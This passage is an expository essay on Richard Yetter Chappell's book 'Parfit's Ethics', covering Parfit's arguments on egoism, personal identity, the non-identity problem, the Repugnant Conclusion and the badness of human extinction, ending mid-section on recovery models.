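# Richard Yetter Chappell's "Parfit's Ethics" and the Parfitian roots of Chappell's longtermism

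## The book, and its cases about reasons and personal identity

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford. His two main works are *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and *On What Matters* (three volumes, 2011 and 2016). Richard Yetter Chappell, who teaches philosophy at the University of Miami, works in the consequentialist tradition. Consequentialists hold that acts matter morally mainly because of how good or bad their outcomes are. Utilitarians are consequentialists who hold that the good we should promote is the well-being of sentient beings. Chappell has also defended longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be among our main moral concerns today.

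Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) introduces Parfit's thought on practical reason, distributive justice, self-defeating moral theories, personal identity and population ethics, along with his late attempt to show that Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism converge. The main text is only 55 printed pages long, according to Chappell's announcement *Get Parfit's Ethics Free (till May 3)* (2021). A free preprint of 12 January 2021 has the same essential content but different page numbers. On page 5 of the preprint, Chappell calls the work an "opinionated guide", one that says where he thinks Parfit went wrong. A year later he recast the book as a series of blog posts, *Parfit in Seven Parts* (2022), because he thought more people read blogs than books. Six of the posts draw heavily on the book, and the seventh, on metaethics, has more new material.

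### Reasons

Parfit was already considering the questions that open the book when he was young. Dancy (2020), in the British Academy memoir *Derek Parfit*, describes a prize essay in which Parfit asked whether a rational person should care equally about every part of their future, and what different views of personal identity imply for rationality. *Reasons and Persons* discusses both questions at length. One of the views it criticizes is Rational Egoism, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever will make their own life go best overall.

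Parfit's counterexample is My Heroic Death. Someone chooses a painful death that will save several other people. They know the facts, are thinking clearly, and most want to do this. They also know that it is worse for them, because if they refused, they would feel no lasting remorse and the rest of their life would be well worth living. The absence of lasting remorse prevents an egoist from justifying the choice as a way to avoid a bad conscience. The egoist therefore has to call the choice irrational, and Chappell sees no fair ground for doing so. An egoist might broaden "interests" to include the rescue itself. Chappell replies that people can reasonably care about a goal far more than its success would benefit them.

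Egoism might still have some deep rationale that outweighs one awkward case. Parfit's more theoretical argument goes after the rationale, and Chappell sets it out with three principles:

- (A) No preference is irrational merely because of its content, even a preference for a small benefit over a much larger one.
- (B) It is irrational to pass up a much larger benefit for a small one just because the small one comes now and the large one later.
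- (C) It is irrational to pass up a much larger benefit for a small one just because the small one is one's own and the large one is somebody else's.

Egoists accept (B) and reject both (A) and (C). They are neutral between times and partial between persons. Parfit finds this unstable because "now" and "I" play parallel roles in a choice, since whoever chooses does so at a particular moment. If I may ask why I should give something up so that others can gain, I may also ask why I should give something up now so that I can gain later. An egoist defending prudence will say that pain is bad because of how it feels, which doesn't depend on when it occurs. Parfit thinks this is an excellent defense of (B). But how pain feels doesn't depend on who suffers it either, so the same defense supports (C). Egoists must either become more impartial or give up their neutrality about time and move toward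 (A).

Egoists have one reply with some force, which is that someone who sits through the dentist's drill today enjoys sound teeth next year, whereas someone who dies for strangers gets nothing back. This reply depends on the assumption that one is, in some deep sense, the same person next year. Parfit challenges that assumption in his work on identity, and Chappell says this work therefore strengthens the case against egoism.

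Principle (A) fits naturally with normative subjectivism, the view that all our reasons come from our desires and that ultimate desires are not open to rational criticism. Chappell reports that most philosophers have abandoned egoism but that many still accept subjectivism. Parfit's first counterexample to subjectivism is a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference, who would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. The man knows he will regret the choice, but he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit concludes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

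Subjectivists can agree that this man is irrational without giving up much of their view. They can say that his desires are incoherent, whatever their objects, because he treats similar pains differently depending on the day of the week. But then he could become coherent by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, and that would make him even less rational.

In *On What Matters*, Parfit uses the Agony Argument against subjectivism. By "agony" he means a state that the sufferer experiences as wholly bad and that leads to no pleasure or other benefit. Parfit holds that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony and a reason to try to avoid it. Subjectivism, as Chappell reads it, supports neither claim. It takes our wants as given, which leaves no room for reasons to want anything. It also implies that people who happen not to care about tomorrow's agony have no reason today to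 prevent it.

The philosopher David Sobel has offered subjectivists a repair, the Reasons Transfer Principle, on which anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. People who will be in agony will want it to stop, which will give them a reason to stop it, so by the principle they have a reason now to help prevent it. Chappell doubts that this is subjectivism in the old spirit, since it gives something outside the agent's present deliberation authority over the present choice. The repair also doesn't address the point about reasons to *want*. Finally, on this view the future desire counts only because the agent will have it, so an equally strong future desire to suffer agony without enjoying it, or to count blades of grass, would give the agent an equally strong reason now.

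That last reply is the strongest. Sobel's principle gives the right answer about how to act whenever agony brings a desire for relief, which may well be always. But it cannot account for any difference in merit between wanting relief and wanting pain. Some subjectivists will say they don't need to account for one, and Chappell's only response to them is the intuition that this is troubling.

If some things matter whatever anyone wants, we can ask where such values exist. Parfit answers that they do not exist "in the universe" at all. He thinks truths about value, like truths about numbers, are objective but imply nothing about what exists. Chappell wonders whether this means objective values have no theoretical drawbacks, as Parfit hoped, or only shows that nobody yet knows what the drawbacks are.

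### Personal identity

Reductionism about personal identity is the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological continuity, with no further fact. Chappell introduces it with the example of a club. Ten people start one, it lapses, and years later one of them revives the idea with new friends. Someone who knows who did what, and when, has nothing left to discover about whether it is the same club, and can only decide whether to call it that. Most people accept this about clubs but not about themselves. In Parfit's Teletransportation case, a machine scans every atom of your brain and body, destroys them, and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The person on Mars has your memories and plans and believes he is you. It seems there must be a fact about whether you have traveled or died.

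In an argument he describes as loosely inspired by Parfit, Chappell asks what fact could make ordinary survival deeply different from replication. We can imagine losing all our memories and turning into a cat, and this seems different from being dead while a cat sits in our place. The difference presumably lies in some featureless container, a mind or soul that stays the same while its contents change. But then nothing in the contents can settle which container is which. Parfit, following Locke, inferred that you might cease to exist while reading a page, and an exactly similar person might take over your body, without anyone ever having evidence of it. Chappell imagines this happening every second, doubts that the idea is even intelligible, and concludes that the contents are what matter. He therefore sees no deep difference between ordinary survival and replication.

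In what Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, the scanner does not destroy you, but it injures your heart so badly that you have only an hour or two left, and your Replica on Mars will outlive you. Parfit compares this to taking a sleeping pill that leaves you awake for an hour and then erases your memory of the second half of it. The person who wakes tomorrow will continue from you as you were before that half hour, not as you are during it. Few people would regard the pill as lethal. Chappell thinks we should probably see the Branch-Line Case, too, as roughly as good as ordinary survival, even if it still feels worse, just as we can feel afraid on a glass floor that we know is safe.

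Chappell goes further than Parfit in rejecting non-reductionism. Parfit thought the view was false but might have been true, had there been good evidence of reincarnation. Chappell calls this a mistake. Suppose that a soul did carry memories and character from Napoleon to a woman called Sally. The soul would then maintain continuity as brains do now, and Sally's being Napoleon would still consist in that continuity. So Chappell is inclined to think that non-reductionism does not make sense. He had raised the question years before in a blog post, *Is Non-reductionism about Identity Possible?* (Chappell, 2007), where a reader objected that his argument treated momentary time-slices as the basic objects, while a non-reductionist starts with things that last through time. The objection has some force against the book too, because people who start with lasting persons will deny that a person's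 identity needs anything to ground it. Nobody could detect a swap, which is a good reason not to believe in swaps, but Chappell needs a further premise to conclude that non-reductionism is incoherent, and he does not provide one.

Parfit's own argument for reductionism is the Combined Spectrum, a long series of possible operations on him. In the first, scientists replace hardly any of his cells. In later ones they replace more, making the result more like Greta Garbo, and in the last they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter. Parfit survives the first operation but not the last. If survival were all or nothing, replacing one extra cell somewhere in the series would make the difference between his living and his dying, say between the neighboring cases that Chappell names Parbo #721 and Parbo #722. Parfit cannot see what that difference would consist in. He concludes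 that "Will that be me?" is an empty question in the middle of the series, since someone who knew how much physical and psychological connection remained would know everything there was to know.

Chappell adds a step that Parfit did not take with this case. We ordinarily think of identity as all or nothing, but the underlying connections come in degrees. If the connections are what we have reason to care about, our concern should fade gradually along the row. The drop from 100 percent Parfit to 90 percent would then be a serious loss even if the name still applies, and it would not matter where the name stops applying.

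Parfit calls the psychological part of those connections Relation R. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) separates its two components. Connectedness is the extent to which memories, intentions and traits carry over directly from one time to another, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, which Steuwer thinks is either there or not. The distinction matters because Parfit and Chappell apply the idea of fading concern to ordinary lives. On their view, a smoker's distant future self is in some respects like another person, so smoking may be less imprudent and more immoral than we suppose.

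Steuwer doubts that self-concern fades like this. Suppose you learn that someone will torture you after you have developed Alzheimer's disease. You will then have few direct connections to your present self, yet the news seems just as horrifying as it would if you were going to be healthy. We dread losing our memories, he says, but it does not follow that we would care less about the person who had lost them. This is persuasive about aging and illness, but less so against the Combined Spectrum, where Parfit does not change into Garbo over time and each case is a single operation with more or fewer new cells. If continuity is all-or-nothing, then somewhere in that range of cases a single cell must again make the difference.

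Parfit's own argument that identity is not what matters uses fission, the division of one person into two. Suppose that the two halves of your brain are fully redundant, so you could lose either without ill effect, and that you go wherever your brain goes. Surgeons transplant each half into a new body. Call the resulting people Lefty and Righty.

1. If only Lefty wakes up, you survive as Lefty. If only Righty wakes up, you survive as Righty.
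2. If both wake up, you cannot be both of them. They are two people (if Lefty later killed Righty, it would be murder and not suicide), and one person cannot be identical to two.
3. You cannot be just one of them either, since each has an equal claim.
4. So if both wake up, you are neither, and strictly speaking you have not survived.
5. But your relation to Lefty, considered by itself, is the same whether or not Righty wakes up in the next room.
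6. What matters in survival depends only on you, the future person and the relations between you.
7. Your relation to Lefty contained everything that matters when he woke up alone. It therefore still does when Righty wakes up too, although identity has gone.

On this account, identity is Relation R plus uniqueness, and uniqueness matters little. One could resist the third step by saying that it is indeterminate which of the two you become. Chappell thinks this indeterminacy only concerns how we describe the case, since all the facts about continuity may be determinate.

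The best-developed objection concerns step 4. Olson (2019), in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival*, argues that Parfit's conclusions rest less on reductionism than on an unstated assumption, a "capacious ontology" of material things. Noonan (2024), in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, explains this as the doctrine that every matter-filled region of space-time contains a thing with exactly its boundaries. If so, one thing runs from your birth through the operation and on as Lefty, while another runs from your birth and on as Righty. Both existed before the operation, in the same place. Somebody therefore survives fission, so the case no longer shows continuity without survival. Parfit could then conclude at most that what matters is the survival of someone who coincides with you now, a much less interesting claim than the one he wanted.

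Noonan thinks the argument fails even without the capacious ontology. He says a person cannot cease to exist unless something happens to that person, and a change elsewhere does not count. Nothing happened to Socrates, for example, when Theaetetus grew taller than him. So if you would have survived as Lefty had the other half of your brain perished, you cannot cease to exist because that half was successfully transplanted into another body. Noonan accepts, however, that Parfit has a good defense of the claim that fission preserves what matters. Nobody seems to have a reason to prefer a transplant of one half alone to fission.

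Noonan also notes that Parfit could reply that persons, like holes, can cease to exist through a merely relational change, as when someone lowers the ground around a hole. Noonan thinks hardly anyone would want to say this, but a reductionist can easily accept it. If "same person" is a description that applies when Relation R holds uniquely, then it stops applying to you and Lefty when Righty wakes up, and nothing dreadful has to happen to anybody. But only someone who already accepts reductionism can give this reply, so Parfit's argument cannot rest on fission alone.

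Olson's extra survivors also don't restore the importance of identity. A permissive ontology includes an object for every filled region of spacetime, even one that consists of your body until midnight and a table from then on. We still need a way to pick out the objects whose futures should concern you, and Relation R is the obvious candidate.

David Lewis also defended the idea that two people share a body before the split. He thought that people extend through time as they do through space, so Lefty and Righty overlap until the operation, much as conjoined twins share some body parts. If you stub your toe before the operation, there is one pain, and it belongs to two lives. This allowed Lewis to maintain that identity is what matters. Chappell sees no significant difference between this view and Parfit's except in the wording, because Lewis lets us stipulate how much R-relatedness it takes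 to bind different stages into one person. If we can stipulate where a person begins and ends, identity cannot be very deep. If Chappell is right, Olson's objection is weaker too, since the additional survivors come from a choice about how to count.

Chappell also disagrees with Parfit about abortion and dementia. Parfit suggested that reductionism helps explain how a fetus gains moral status by degrees and how a patient with dementia may lose it. Chappell agrees that moral status comes in degrees but thinks it doesn't depend on personal identity. Even if the original person no longer exists, the patient may still be a person, and killing that person would presumably be wrong.

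This leaves open how much Relation R matters, and Parfit did not commit himself. He thought one could defensibly claim or deny that it gives us reason for special concern about our futures. On the bleaker reading, tomorrow's person is a new one, like a close relative who will inherit your memories, and you are mistaken to look forward to his experiences. Chappell resists this partly because he thinks the further fact is impossible. If survival could never have involved anything more than Relation R, then Relation R provides everything we could sensibly require for anticipation. He concedes that this argument is not decisive, since someone could reply that anticipation has always presupposed something impossible.

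His other ground for resisting the bleak reading is what it would imply about killing. If nobody survives the present moment, shooting someone only prevents a new, similar person from existing in the next. Killing would then be no worse than failing to create someone, and guns would be "contraceptive agents". A determined skeptic could accept that, or explain the wrong of killing by appeal to the victim's present desires. Chappell takes the implication to show how much the bleak reading would force us to revise. He has continued to defend the difference between killing and failing to create, in a post that he summarizes in *2022 in review* (Chappell 2022) as allowing person-directed reasons alongside impersonal ones.

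## Using up resources and adding people: future generations and the Repugnant Conclusion

Unlike killing, which takes a future away from a person who exists, failing to create someone leaves nobody worse off. Parfit showed that our choices about who will exist in future generations can still make things worse, even if everyone who does exist has a decent life. Population ethics, the field that grew out of his work, studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

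### Depletion

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) claims that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time they did. Any large policy affects who meets whom and when couples have children, and these effects spread over time. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

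In Parfit's Depletion case, a community must either deplete or conserve certain resources. Compared with Conservation, Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. Most of us think Depletion is the worse choice. This is hard to explain if we accept the narrow person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it.

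1. Depletion is better for people who are alive now.
2. After a century or two, the community contains nobody who would have been born under both policies.
3. The badly-off people who live then would therefore never have existed under Conservation. Since their lives are worth living, Depletion is not worse for them.
4. The happier people who would have lived under Conservation never exist, so on the narrow view their absence doesn't count against Depletion.
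5. Depletion is therefore better for some people and worse for nobody.

Chappell imagines polling everyone who ever lives after the choice of Depletion. They would all have reason to be glad of the choice, even those living in the depleted centuries. He finds it absurd to conclude from this that Depletion is better, so he rejects the narrow view.

Parfit calls this the Non-Identity Problem. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) uses two cases to argue against solving it by finding some wrong that Depletion does to the later people, such as violating their rights, even though it doesn't leave them worse off. Any child Sarah has will die at forty of a disease that causes no trouble before then. Clare will have such a child if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Most of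 us think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So the objection to Clare's choice must involve the other child, who never exists.

Chappell offers two ways to take that other child into account. We can appeal to impersonal value, such as the total or average well-being of humanity, which Depletion lowers. Or we can adopt the wide person-affecting view, on which being brought into a good life can benefit a person, so one outcome can be worse than another because the other would have benefited people more. The two approaches give similar verdicts, but Chappell thinks the wide view better captures the intuition that individual people are what ultimately matter. Parfit also came to prefer the wide view. In 1984 he proposed an impersonal principle for these cases, but in the 2017 paper he calls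 that "a bad mistake".

The wide view requires that existence can be a benefit, and many people deny this because never existing would not have been worse for anyone. Parfit asks them to consider Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. That life would be bad for Sam, even though there would have been no Sam to enjoy escaping it. If existence can harm someone in this way, it is hard to see why it can't also benefit someone. A stubborn opponent could still say that Sam's life is bad only impersonally. In 1984 Parfit himself thought it defensible either to claim or to deny that causing someone to exist can benefit them.

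He has a better argument against judging outcomes by what is worse for people, and it doesn't need Sam. Suppose there are three possible outcomes:

- Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50.
- Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25.
- Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10.

The second outcome is better than the first for Kate, the only person in both, and the third is better than the second for Ruth. If we compared the outcomes this way, we would have to say that each is better than the one before, even though the total years lived fall from 120 to 85 to 40. The wide view ranks the outcomes correctly because it counts Mary's seventy years as good for her.

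### Adding people

If existing is a benefit, then creating more people creates more benefits, which raises a new problem. On the Total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being in it. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* by Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) gives the example of a hundred people at level 10, which is as good on this view as two hundred at level 5. The same reasoning leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit compares the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which together may hold more milk than a few full ones.

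Rejecting the Total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox reaches it from two principles that seem much more modest. The first, Mere Addition, is that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make a world worse. The second is that a change makes a world better if it makes people more equal and also raises total well-being. The numbers below are illustrative and come from neither Parfit nor Chappell.

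| World | People and their level of well-being | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100, 10 at 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
| B | 20 at 65 | 1,300 | 65 |
| B+ | 20 at 65, 20 at 15 | 1,600 | 40 |
| C | 40 at 42 | 1,680 | 42 |
| C+ | 40 at 42, 40 at 10 | 2,080 | 26 |
| D | 80 at 27 | 2,160 | 27 |

A+ is A with ten extra people whose lives are worth living, so A+ is no worse than A. From A+ to B, the ten best-off people lose 35 each and the other ten gain 45 each, so B is better than A+. It seems to follow that B is at least as good as A. The same two moves lead from B to C and from C to D. Each round doubles the population, raises total well-being and lowers the quality of life, and the series can continue until it reaches a world Z where an enormous population has lives barely worth living.

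Chappell points out in a footnote that this argument has a gap. A+ could be no worse than A without being at least as good as A. The two might be imprecisely comparable, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. B could then be better than A+ without being better than A.

Benign Addition is like Mere Addition except that the original people also become slightly better off. Huemer, who thinks we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion, uses it in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) to reach Z in two steps. World A has a million people at level 100. In A+ the same million are at 101, and there are 99 million more people at level 1. In Z all 100 million are at level 3. Total well-being rises from 100 million to 200 million to 300 million. A+ is better than A by Benign Addition, and Z is better than A+ because it is more equal and has higher total and average well-being. So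 Z is better than A.

Huemer supports Benign Addition with his Modal Pareto Principle, under which one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest. The original million prefer A+ because they gain a point, and the newcomers prefer it because they would rather have a life at level 1 than no life. Some philosophers won't count the newcomers' preferences because the newcomers don't exist in A. Huemer replies that even if we ignore the newcomers, A+ is still better for everyone else.

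Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion but accepts the equality step and the transitivity of "better than" has to deny that A+ is better than A. That means rejecting the Modal Pareto Principle and holding that the world all 100 million people prefer is no improvement. Chappell sees a stark divide between moral individualism, on which each life adds its own value to the world, and value holism, on which the value an extra life adds depends on what other lives there are.

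Huemer would rather give up the intuition that A is better. He suspects that we compare A and Z by imagining living in each, which doesn't help us judge the value of all the other lives in Z. He also suspects that all numbers above a certain size feel the same to us. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, replies that we don't need to imagine a vast number to understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough. That is true, but understanding a belief doesn't make it reliable, and we might hold this one because we fail to appreciate how small amounts add up. Huemer's explanation therefore gives us some reason to doubt the intuition, though it doesn't show that the intuition is false.

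### Averages and caps

A holist can say that adding mediocre lives to a world in which everyone flourishes makes the world as a whole worse, even if those lives aren't bad in themselves. The simplest version of this position is the Average view, which ranks outcomes by their average well-being. In the table, the average falls from 100 in A to 60 in A+, so on this view A+ is worse than A and the argument fails at its first step.

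Parfit's Hell Three case shows a problem with the Average view. In it, most people's lives are much worse than nothing, because sadistic tyrants make them suffer and prevent them from killing themselves. The tyrants truthfully promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less. Suppose ten people have a well-being level of −100, and they have ten children at −90. The average rises to −95, so the Average view implies that they ought to have the children. Chappell regards this objection as decisive and thinks any acceptable theory must count adding miserable lives as bad in itself.

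More careful holists treat happy and miserable lives differently. They hold that each extra happy life adds less value, with the total approaching some upper limit, so that Z can never be as good as A, while every miserable life counts in full. Parfit objects that this can turn a good world into a terrible one just by making it bigger. Suppose that happy lives can never add more than 1,000 units of value in total, and that each miserable life subtracts 10. If a world with ten billion happy people and one miserable person is already close to the limit, its value is about 990. If that world becomes two hundred times larger in the same proportions, it has two trillion happy people and two hundred miserable ones. The happy lives still add at most 1,000 and the miserable ones subtract 2,000, so the larger world is much worse than an empty universe.

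Holists could also limit the badness of miserable lives, but Parfit thinks we can't defensibly claim that additional suffering matters less and less as the number of sufferers grows. He seems right, so holists need a view on which happy lives can make up for miserable ones but extra happy lives don't improve the world indefinitely.

Chappell thinks this may be possible. Let H be utopia A plus a great many happy lives, and let H− be H plus a tiny proportion of miserable lives. He wants room for three claims: H is not better than A, H− is not worse than A, and H is better than H−. If values are numbers, these claims contradict one another, because H− would be at least as good as A, and A at least as good as H, so H− would be at least as good as H. But the claims are consistent if A is only imprecisely comparable with H and H−, as perhaps it is, just as Mozart's creative genius is neither greater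 than Michelangelo's nor exactly equal to it. This shows that a holist theory could have the right structure, although Chappell doesn't supply the theory.

Parfit's deepest objection to holism is that it makes the value of a life depend on "irrelevant facts about other people's lives." Chappell finds this objection forceful but notes that a holist will call it question-begging, since the two sides disagree about whether those facts are irrelevant. He concludes that, without a strong independent objection, one may reasonably hope for a holist theory that justifies our resistance to the Repugnant Conclusion, though Parfit thought the prospects were poor.

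### Parfit's late proposals

Parfit kept looking for an individualist solution until the end of his life. In his 2017 paper, which he submitted unfinished the day before he died, he splits the wide view in two. On the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. He compares a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total benefit, but each person gets a thousandth as much. Parfit thinks we can plausibly give more weight to the benefit to each person, and so judge the larger population worse.

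This settles his example but not the general problem. If we multiply the larger population by ten thousand, its total benefit becomes a million times that of the smaller one, while each person still gets a thousandth as much. The principle doesn't determine which of these differences matters more. Parfit recognized this and suggested a further belief that blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, namely that no increase in the sum of benefits can outweigh a great loss in quality if the benefits come in much worse lives.

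Parfit's other proposal, which Chappell reports from a talk, is that two worlds are less precisely comparable when they contain different numbers of people. If we add lives of very slight value, the growing margin of imprecision may exceed the value they add. Chappell points out that this shows only that Z is not better than A, which falls short of the intuition that Z is worse. The proposal also conflicts with the Modal Pareto Principle, though not with a weaker version on which the world everyone prefers must be no worse.

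Parfit makes a stronger claim in his 2016 paper. On his Imprecise Lexical View, many excellent lives are better than any number of much less good ones, so Z is worse than A. A familiar objection uses a long series of worlds, each larger than the last and with slightly less good lives. If no number of lives at the bottom can match those at the top, there must, it seems, be a sharp break between two nearly identical levels. Parfit answers that neighboring worlds may be imprecisely equal, and that this relation isn't transitive. Being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the first writer's life is worse than the second's. Similarly, each world in the series may be no worse than the one before it, even though Z is worse than A.

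The version of the argument that uses Benign Addition is harder for Parfit. He imagines a first world where everyone is at level 100. In the second, those people are at 101, and a million times as many others are at 95. In the third, everyone in the second world is at 99. Parfit accepts that the second world is better than the first, so in this argument he doesn't have to give up the Modal Pareto Principle. Instead he denies that the third world is better than the second, and says they are imprecisely equal because the best lives in the third are slightly less good. But the people at the top lose only 2 points each, while a million times as many people gain 4 each, so the gains are two million times the losses. Parfit admits that his denial is "not in itself plausible" and defends it only as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. That seems a serious weakness in his position, especially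 since he cared so much about helping the worse off.

Later work has not made the proposal look much more attractive. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) object that Parfit's imprecise equality lacks structure. They consider an improved version by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which incommensurability comes in degrees, and argue that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks. Chappell concludes in the book that there is reason to think every response will have significantly counterintuitive implications.

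### The same trade-off within one life

Some people try to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by denying that good lives add value to the world. If the extra people in A+ make it neither better nor worse, no series of additions can make Z better than A. Chappell argued against this view after the book, in *Puzzles for Everyone*, and repeated the argument in 2024. He first notes that the denial achieves little, since it implies only that A and Z are on a par, while most people who find the conclusion repugnant think A is better.

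Chappell's main point is that the same puzzle arises within a single life. If the value of each moment simply adds up, a long enough life of drab moments, each barely better than nothing, is better for you than a century in utopia. That seems as wrong as the claim about populations. But we can't avoid it by denying that extra good time has value, because then an early death would do you no harm. We need some other way to weigh quantity against quality within a life, and Chappell sees no reason not to use it for populations too. He hopes the answer will be a view on which the value of additions varies, but he is far from confident.

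Parfit himself had described the single-life version in the 2016 paper. He considers an argument that a very much longer life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops would be better, and he rejects it on the same lexical grounds on which he rejects the Repugnant Conclusion. Francis (2023) connects the two problems more tightly in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, showing that Pareto principles and very minimal principles of prudence together imply a version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

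*Puzzles for Some*, a reply to Chappell, objects that these are problems only for people tempted by very formal theories of morality, whose background assumptions others may reject. Chappell answers that refusing to rank the outcomes leaves a gap in a theory, and that filling it would probably produce results just as awkward. His answer is fair in the case of the drab life, because the question of which of two lives would be better for you is hard to dismiss as an artifact of formal theory.

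A more specific reply is that a life is a unit in a way that a population isn't. One person gets both the quality and the quantity of a life, so it makes sense to judge the life as a whole, and a holist solution that works for lives may not work for populations. But Parfit's reductionism makes this reply harder to defend. Chappell notes in the book that if personal identity is less deep than we suppose, so is the difference between trade-offs within a life and trade-offs between lives.

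## A war that kills everyone: how much worse extinction is

The wide person-affecting view counts people who never get to exist, and human extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from existing. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how much worse this makes it than other disasters. He compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity.
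3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit ranks peace as better than a war that kills 99 percent of people, and that war as better than one that kills everyone. He expects most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thinks the difference between that war and extinction is "very much greater."

His reason is that most of human history may still lie ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If this possible history were a day, we would have lived through less than a second of it.

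Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, which extinction would vastly reduce. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that destroying humanity would be by far the greatest crime conceivable. Other people see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care most about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world community. They would agree because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically without religion only since about 1960. His argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, which helps because he rejected the Repugnant Conclusion and admitted that he had not found a theory that avoids it.

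Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that extinction would prevent F future lives, and that the 99 percent war would prevent none of them. Suppose also that a death and a life that never begins are equal losses. The war gap is then 7.92 billion deaths. The extinction gap is the remaining 80 million deaths plus F, so it is larger if F exceeds 7.84 billion, slightly less than the current population in this example. On the narrow person-affecting view, F counts for nothing, and the war gap is 99 times the extinction gap.

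Most of us don't think a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, but F may be so large that this hardly matters. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) assumes a stable population of 10 billion for a billion years and allows up to a thousand years for recovery from the 99 percent war. On these assumptions, the extinction gap is more than a million times as large as the war gap, measured in years of life. If people live a century each, his figures imply 100 million billion future lives. Even if each counted a millionth as much as a present life, together they would count as much as 100 billion present lives.

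The population chapter of *Parfit's Ethics* does not discuss this comparison. Chappell ends the book, on pages 126 and 127 of the preprint, with a long passage from the third volume of *On What Matters*. Parfit says there that it "greatly matters" that rich people fail to prevent the suffering and early deaths of the poorest, and that the rich ought to transfer at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn. But he says that how we respond to risks to humanity's survival "now matters most". He adds that if we get through the next few centuries, our descendants could end these risks by spreading through the galaxy. In a footnote, Chappell refers readers to Peter Singer's 2009 book on global poverty and Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit*, Parfit had planned to write about both subjects in a further volume on practical questions.

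### Public opinion

Parfit was right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. They then asked those who ranked the outcomes in that order which of the two gaps was greater.

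Some participants saw one of four other versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. The third included a reminder that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. In the fourth, survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who thought the extinction gap was greater.

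| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues surveyed 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Among the public, every difference from the basic version was statistically significant except the American result for sterilization. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences.

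That explains part of the result. But half of the British participants still thought the war gap was greater after reading a reminder about the future, so some of them may doubt that the future will be good, or that extra happy lives make the world better. The utopia version guarantees recovery, makes the future wonderful and mentions that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell which of these persuaded people.

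People who think extinction would be bad may still rank other problems above preventing it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two thirds of American and 70 percent of Chinese participants thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought the chance would have to be 30 percent for preventing it to become society's highest priority.

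### Recovery

The arithmetic above assumed that humanity would recover from the 99 percent war. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question this assumption. They grant for the sake of argument that every good life adds equal value whenever someone lives it, and that most lives will come in the far future. But whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have, and they consider three models of that:

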